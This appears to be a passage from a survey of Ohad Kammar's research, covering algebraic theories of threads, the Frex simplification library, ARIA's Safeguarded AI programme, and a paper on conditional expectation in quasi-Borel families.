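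To build such orders, Kammar and colleagues defined a shortcut, `node`, that creates a thread which waits for a given set of threads, performs one action and stops. It satisfies two equations. Creating two nodes in either order gives the same result if neither waits for the other. If thread b has waited for every thread in a set S, then waiting for b is the same as waiting for b and all of S. In the example, a fifth thread that waits for C does not need to wait for A and B as well. They proved that any two `node` programs with the same partial order are equal by these two equations.

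The full theory, with `fork` and `wait`, has eight equations. They include an associativity law for `fork`, and a law that removes threads with nothing useful to do. For example, if a child only waits for thread b and then stops, the parent can use b directly:

`fork(a.x(a), wait(b, stop)) = x(b)`

The eight equations are complete in two ways. First, if two finished programs have the same partial order, the equations prove them equal. Second, if two programs with gaps, where x or y stands for missing code, agree however the gaps are filled, the equations prove them equal too. Adding a ninth equation that does not follow from the eight would therefore make some finished programs with different partial orders equal.

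The theory also answers an old objection. Under algebraic effects, whatever follows an operation runs in each of its branches, so running two programs in parallel commutes with sequencing. The objection is that this seems wrong if sequencing means finishing one job before starting another. The authors point out that sequencing doesn't mean this. In `stop; x`, for example, the program never reaches `x` because the thread has ended. To finish one job before starting another, a thread must fork a child and wait for it, and running in parallel does not commute with forking and waiting.

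The authors call their setting "very idealized". Every program terminates, a child can never wait for its parent, and threads share no memory, so they cannot interfere. A theory of threads in everyday software would also need to cover recursion and conflict.

### Shared memory, processors and syntax

Kammar has studied shared memory separately, with Yotam Dvir and Ori Lahav of Tel Aviv University. Lahav lists four joint papers from 2022 to 2025, one of them also with Gordon Plotkin. The latest, in the journal TOPLAS, concerns release/acquire concurrency, which C and C++ support. On modern hardware, different threads may see writes to memory in different orders. Under release/acquire, a thread that reads a value also sees everything the writing thread had done before it wrote that value. Kammar, Dvir and Lahav adapted an approach by Stephen Brookes, who described a thread by the steps it takes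 and the gaps in which other threads may change memory. *Precise exceptions in relaxed architectures*, a 2025 paper with Peter Sewell's group, deals with the processor itself. An exception interrupts a program, for instance when a memory access fails, and the code that takes over relies on the program having stopped cleanly between two instructions. What that means is hard to define on a processor that visibly reorders memory accesses. The paper shared the Best Paper Award at ISCA, a leading conference on computer architecture.

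Proofs about programming languages also involve a lot of repetition. A semantics normally needs a substitution lemma, which researchers usually prove again for each new language. The lemma says that replacing a variable in a program has the expected effect on the program's meaning. For instance, the meaning of x + 1 is a function of x, and substituting 5 for x must give the value of that function at 5. *Modular Abstract Syntax Trees (MAST)* (Marcelo Fiore, Kammar and colleagues, 2025) divides the proof into pieces, one for each language feature. An older theory by Fiore, Plotkin and Daniele Turi treated all kinds of expression alike, but in many languages a variable can stand for a value and not for an unfinished computation. The 2025 paper therefore separates kinds of expression, called sorts, into "first-class" sorts, which variables can stand for, and "second-class" sorts, which they cannot.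 In its case study, combining the pieces gives substitution lemmas for 2⁷ = 128 languages.

### Frex

Frex, a software library for simplifying algebraic expressions, helps people who program with dependent types. A dependent type is a type that depends on a value, such as the type of lists of length n. Suppose a function merges a list of length n with one of length m, and its type gives the length of the result as n + m. If the second list is empty, the function returns the first, which has length n, but the type gives the length as n + 0. In Idris 2, a dependently typed language designed by Edwin Brady, the type checker automatically works out that 0 + m is m, but not that n + 0 is n, so the programmer has to supply a proof. Many such proofs are routine algebra, and Allais, Brady and colleagues (2023) set out to automate them in *Frex*. They presented the work at ICFP in 2025.

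The name is short for *free extension*. To extend the natural numbers by x and y, one adds the variables and everything that addition can make from them, with no equations beyond those that the laws of addition and ordinary arithmetic require. Because the order of addition does not matter, each expression comes down to a constant and a count of each variable:

```
x + 3              ->  (3, [1, 0])
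y + 4              ->  (4, [0, 1])
(x + 3) + (y + 4)  ->  (7, [1, 1])
```

The last line stands for x + y + 7. To check an equation, Frex works out both sides this way and compares the results. It can also use a *free algebra*, which has variables but no known constants. With a free algebra, Frex can prove equations that hold in every structure obeying the same laws, but it cannot add 3 and 4 to get 7.

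Other structures need different representations. Order matters when text strings are joined, so Frex uses a list that alternates between known strings and variables. Frex expresses the definition of a free extension as a type, so the code for a new simplifier compiles only if it includes a proof that its representation fits the definition. A simplifier that compiles will find every equation that follows from the laws and the known constants. Existing libraries could often do the same, but did not enforce it through types. The guarantee is a little weaker in Idris 2, because the language's logic is inconsistent and could in principle accept a false proof. The team also wrote a version in Agda, a language for writing proofs, with its strict safety settings on.

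Frex can print its proofs, or turn them into separate files that Idris 2 can check without Frex. The proofs are not elegant, and one showing that (x + 3) + 2 = 5 + x takes 24 steps.

Allais and colleagues tested Frex on an old desktop computer. Checking took under 0.1 seconds for expressions of up to size 6 when order did not matter, and up to size 14 when it did. It generally took less than a second up to about size 30, and only a few expressions, all of size 45 or more, took over ten seconds. Equations in ordinary programs are mostly small, so this is fast enough for interactive work. The team also rebuilt an earlier program for binary arithmetic and found Frex reasonable to use. Their main complaint was having to retype each equation when calling Frex. Finding the equation automatically worked on some examples, but in Idris 2 it failed on one as simple as (x + 1) + y = x + (1 + y), because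 the language rewrites 1 + y before Frex receives it.

To test how easily others could extend the library, the team asked one developer to add a simplifier for lists with a reverse operation. The work took two weeks, and for part of that time Idris 2 took five minutes or more to check every two or three new lines. The developer already knew Frex well, so the test gives little evidence of how an outsider would fare. The slow checking led to improvements in Idris 2, whose test suite now includes Frex.

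The version of Frex that the team evaluated covers only three kinds of structure, each with one way of combining two elements. It can handle addition or multiplication, but not expressions that mix the two. An earlier library by Jeremy Yallop, Tamara von Glehn and Kammar (2018), which introduced free extensions as a way to make programs run faster, already covers some structures with both operations. Moving these structures into Frex requires a machine-checked proof of completeness for each one.

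## The Safeguarded AI grant and dependently typed probability, 2024 to 2026

Quasi-Borel spaces, sets with chosen random elements that Kammar helped introduce in 2017, became the basis of a project in Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme's founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposed that an AI system should run something critical, such as an electricity grid, only with a proof that it is safe. The proof needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's surroundings behave, and a specification, which states what counts as safe. For example, a specification might require that the chance of the system harming anyone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing be below 1 in 10,000. An AI searches for a proof certificate, evidence that the system meets the specification in the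 world model, and a simple, trusted program checks it. The programme's theory strand was to supply the languages for world models, specifications and certificates. These languages had to express uncertainty because a world model must cover everything that might happen. Dalrymple wanted them to combine ordinary probability with Knightian uncertainty, in which the possibilities have no known probabilities, as when an engineer knows that a pump can fail but has no basis for saying how likely that is.

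### Kammar's project

Kammar led a project called "Safety: Core Representation Underlying Safeguarded AI", with Justus Matthiesen and Jesse Sigal. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page on the theory teams, they planned to design a calculus, a small formal language with precise rules, as a common setting for stochastic processes. The calculus would use quasi-Borel spaces to give its programs meaning. A stochastic process, such as electricity demand over a day, is a random function of time, and quasi-Borel spaces handle random functions well.

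The syntax was meant to suit type-checking, which lets a computer reject badly formed models, and versioning, which matters because people keep revising their models. In its *Safeguarded AI* call for proposals (2024), ARIA asked for languages in which a small change to one component would require only a small change to the proof. Kammar's team also planned to connect its calculus with other teams' work by translating their formalisms into it or the reverse. The description mentions imprecise probability, which uses sets of distributions instead of a single one.

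ARIA has not published a sum or dates for Kammar's project. According to the call, applications opened on 11 April 2024, and ARIA planned to announce its decisions on 10 July and sign grants within eight weeks. It set aside up to £3.5 million for the theory strand's first year and expected to make 10 to 16 awards, though it later listed 22 projects. The first phase was to end in September 2025. A second, with an estimated budget of £1.9 million, would run for another year, and existing teams had to apply again. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page marked Kammar's project "Closed" by November 2025. In August 2026 it was still marked that way, as were six of the other theory projects, and ARIA gave no reason.

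By May 2026, ARIA had cancelled the programme's planned machine-learning strand and moved its £18 million into tooling, the area that includes theory. Nora Ammann, who had succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, published a new thesis that month. In *Safeguarded AI*, she explained that AI had advanced faster than expected and that international agreement on the original approach had become less likely. The applications strand turned to cybersecurity, but the theory strand changed much less. Its aim is still a common modelling language that covers both kinds of uncertainty, and in her thesis Ammann bets on category theory and diagrams to provide it. When she took over, ARIA said on its *Safeguarded AI* page that existing contracts, funding and objectives in tooling would stay the same.

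A limited search, focused on the grant, found no public statement by Kammar on AI safety, risk or governance. ARIA set the programme's aims and published the description of his project, so neither is evidence of his own views.

### Two papers

Two papers from 2026 credit the grant. Kammar and Pretnar (2026), in *Mathematical foundations for symmetric programming and reasoning*, deal with symmetry rather than probability. In the game 2048, a player slides numbered tiles left, right, up or down. A programmer can write the code for sliding left and get the other three directions from it: rotate the board until the chosen direction points left, slide, and rotate back. In general, if f handles the standard cases and c(x) is a symmetry that turns x into a standard case, the full function is

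`F(x) = c(x)⁻¹ · f(c(x) · x)`

where the dot means "apply the symmetry to". Kammar and Pretnar worked out when F is the only function that extends f and respects the symmetry. They also extended the method to dependent types, where it covers proofs that begin "without loss of generality". They left an implementation for later.

The other paper is closer to the project that ARIA described. In *A Convenient Fibration for Dependently-Typed Probability Theory*, presented at LICS 2026, Danel Ahman (University of Tartu), Kammar and Rasmus Møgelberg (IT University of Copenhagen) developed the structure that quasi-Borel spaces need to interpret dependent types. Matthiesen and Sigal are not authors, but the acknowledgements include them for discussions. The acknowledgements also include participants at meetings as far back as 2022, so the research probably began before the grant.

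### Spaces that depend on values

Dependent types suit probability because its spaces and conditions often depend on values. For example, a uniform distribution is defined on an interval [a, b], which depends on a and b. Whether a quantity has a finite average depends on the distribution.

Ahman and colleagues describe such cases with *quasi-Borel families*. A family over a quasi-Borel space Γ, called the context, assigns a set A(γ) to each point γ of Γ. Each point consists of the values on which its set depends. The context may itself be random, so the family also needs random elements that depend on those of the context. For each random element υ of Γ, these are a chosen collection of functions α such that α(r) belongs to A(υ(r)) for every real number r.

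For intervals, υ gives a random pair of endpoints and α gives a point between them, such as the midpoint. The three axioms for quasi-Borel spaces carry over, but apply to υ and α together.

Substituting into a family in two steps also needs to give the same result as substituting once. For example, in the family of intervals [0, n], substituting m + 1 for n gives [0, m + 1], and then substituting 4 for m gives [0, 5]. Substituting 5 for n directly should give exactly the same interval. In the standard approach, however, a family is one large space of labelled points (n, x), and each substitution may add another label. The number 2 becomes (4, (5, 2)) by the first route and (5, 2) by the second, so the two intervals match point for point but are not equal. A type checker treats the two types as identical, so a model in which they differ needs conversions between them and a proof that all the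 conversions agree.

Ahman and colleagues made substitution *strict*, meaning that both routes give exactly the same result. If θ is the substitution, the new set at γ is A(θ(γ)), and its random elements over υ are the old ones over θ ∘ υ. Both routes then lead to the original set at 5, with no extra labels. Strictness makes the theory easier to use, but the probability results do not depend on it. The team first developed those results with the standard approach, then switched because they found that approach inconvenient.

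Distributions can depend on the context too. At each γ, the family P(A) contains the probability distributions on A(γ). To sample uniformly from [a, b], a program can draw r uniformly between 0 and 1 and return a + r(b − a). This formula covers all intervals and is measurable in a, b and r together, so a program can choose an interval at random and then draw a point from it. Ahman and colleagues require every random element of P(A) to come from a jointly measurable sampling function of this kind. Taking distributions on the whole space of pairs (γ, a) and keeping those that stay at a single γ gives a different family, which does not behave properly under substitution. A second construction allows weights with any total, which Bayesian inference needs.

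The paper compares this model with two others. William Smith's model uses continuous functions and has a notion of convergence for distributions that quasi-Borel spaces lack, but it does not provide every space of dependent functions. Toby St Clere Smithe first used ordinary measure theory, then switched to quasi-Borel spaces in a revision after a gap was found in a proof.

### One die, two observations

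The main theorem is about conditional expectation, the average value of an unknown quantity given what someone has observed. Suppose someone rolls a fair die and reveals only one fact about the result.

| Observation | Answer | Possible rolls | Probability of answer | Expected roll |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is it odd? | yes | 1, 3, 5 | 1/2 | 3 |
| Is it odd? | no | 2, 4, 6 | 1/2 | 4 |
| Is it at least 5? | yes | 5, 6 | 1/3 | 5.5 |
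| Is it at least 5? | no | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2/3 | 2.5 |

Let μ be the distribution of the roll, f the quantity of interest (here the roll itself), and H the observation map, which sends each roll to an answer. The conditional expectation is a function g from answers to numbers. For the first question, g(yes) = 3 and g(no) = 4.

The formal definition requires that, for each test function φ of the answer, the average of f × φ(H) over all rolls equals the average of g × φ over all answers. For the first question, if φ is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", both averages are 1.5, since (1 + 3 + 5)/6 = 1.5 and 3 × 1/2 = 1.5.

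Textbooks usually fix the observation H before studying g. Ahman and colleagues treat H as an input alongside μ and f, and prove that g depends measurably on all three. In a quasi-Borel space, this means that random inputs always produce a proper random output. If a program tosses a coin to decide which of the two questions to ask about the die, g is also random. Half the time it sends "yes" to 3 and "no" to 4, and the other half it sends "yes" to 5.5 and "no" to 2.5. Because g depends measurably on H, this is a legitimate random function that the program can use.

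The guarantee is trivial for a die, because there are only 2⁶ = 64 yes-or-no questions about six faces, but it is harder to establish for infinitely many questions. Suppose x is uniform between 0 and 1, and the question is whether x is at least t. The expected value of x is (1 + t)/2 for "yes" and t/2 for "no", and both change smoothly with t. But if t = 0, "no" has probability zero, so any value for it would satisfy the definition. The same is true of conditional expectations in general on events of probability zero. Choosing g separately for each H could therefore give answers that are each correct but together are not measurable in H. The theorem provides a choice that works for all observation maps together.

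This result has no general statement in classical measure theory because, by Aumann's theorem, the set of observation maps may have no σ-algebra that makes evaluation measurable. The statement also relies on dependent types, because the set of correct functions g depends on μ, H and f.

### Assumptions and proof

The theorem assumes that f is integrable (the average of its absolute value is finite). The space of answers must also be *separable*, meaning that a countable list of events can approximate any event in the space. For any event and any margin of error, some event on the list differs from it with a probability below that margin. Standard Borel spaces, such as the real line, meet this condition automatically. For other spaces, the construction takes the list as an input. The space of underlying outcomes need not be separable, so it can be a space of functions.

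The proof adapts a textbook argument by David Williams. It starts with quantities whose square has a finite average. From the list of events, Ahman and colleagues build a sequence of basis functions φ₁, φ₂, … on the answers. Each has an average square of 1, the product of any two different ones averages zero, and combinations of them can approximate every function on the answers that has a finite average square. Then

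`g = ⟨f, φ₁ ∘ H⟩ φ₁ + ⟨f, φ₂ ∘ H⟩ φ₂ + …`

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the average of the product of two functions.

When the question is whether the die shows an odd number, one basis function is √2 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The average of its product with the roll is √2 × (1 + 3 + 5)/6 = 1.5√2. Multiplying this by √2 gives 3, the expected roll when the answer is "yes". When the question is whether the roll is at least 5, "yes" has probability 1/3, so the basis function is √3 for "yes", and the same calculation gives 3 × (5 + 6)/6 = 5.5. The procedure is the same for every H, and each step is measurable in H. For other integrable quantities, the proof treats the positive and negative parts separately, cuts each off at a limit n, and lets n grow.

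Ahman and colleagues suggest using observation maps to study martingales, random processes that model fair games. Textbooks represent a player's knowledge at time t as a collection of events. An observation map can instead return the history of the game up to t, in a space that depends on t. That space is made of functions, so it does not automatically meet the theorem's separability condition.

### From the theorem to a real AI system

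The paper's theorem about conditional expectation falls far short of assurance about an AI system. A measurable function need not be computable, and the infinite sums and limits in the proof don't amount to a practical algorithm. The paper doesn't model a neural network or controller, or give a bound on harm. Its distributions have definite probabilities, so it handles only one of the two kinds of uncertainty that the programme was meant to cover. It supplies meanings for a language like the one in Kammar's project description, but leaves the formal calculus to later work.

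Users would also need a logic for proving facts about their models. *Sheaf Semantics of Probabilistic Programs* argues that earlier work, including that on quasi-Borel spaces, paid too little attention to properties such as independence. It develops a logic for these properties in a different semantic model.

Even with all these pieces in place, a proof guarantees its conclusion about the real world only if its world model is accurate. For example, one can prove that the expected value of an even roll of a fair die is 4. But suppose the real die shows 6 a third of the time and the other five faces equally often. The expected value of an even roll is then 14/3, or about 4.7, so the conclusion is false for the real die even though the proof contains no error.

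The programme's reply is to check the model as well as the proof. Dalrymple wanted people to audit world models and review every change, and wanted systems to monitor whether incoming data still fit the model. ARIA also asked for proofs that hold for a whole class of models. For the die, such a proof could cover every probability of a six from 1/6 to 1/3, with the other faces equally likely, and show that the expected value of an even roll is between 4 and 14/3. In the 2026 thesis, Ammann acknowledges that as AI does more of the proving, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions. The programme therefore funds tools to help people examine them.

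This is a reasonable reply, but some of the risk remains. A class of models helps only if it includes the real die, and auditors can miss a possibility that nobody has thought of. Monitoring takes time. In 60 rolls, a fair die shows about 10 sixes and the loaded one about 20, which is a clear difference, but by then a controller may have acted on the wrong model 60 times. One option in Dalrymple's thesis is a backup controller that takes over whenever the system cannot certify its next action as safe, but the proof that the backup is safe also depends on the world model.
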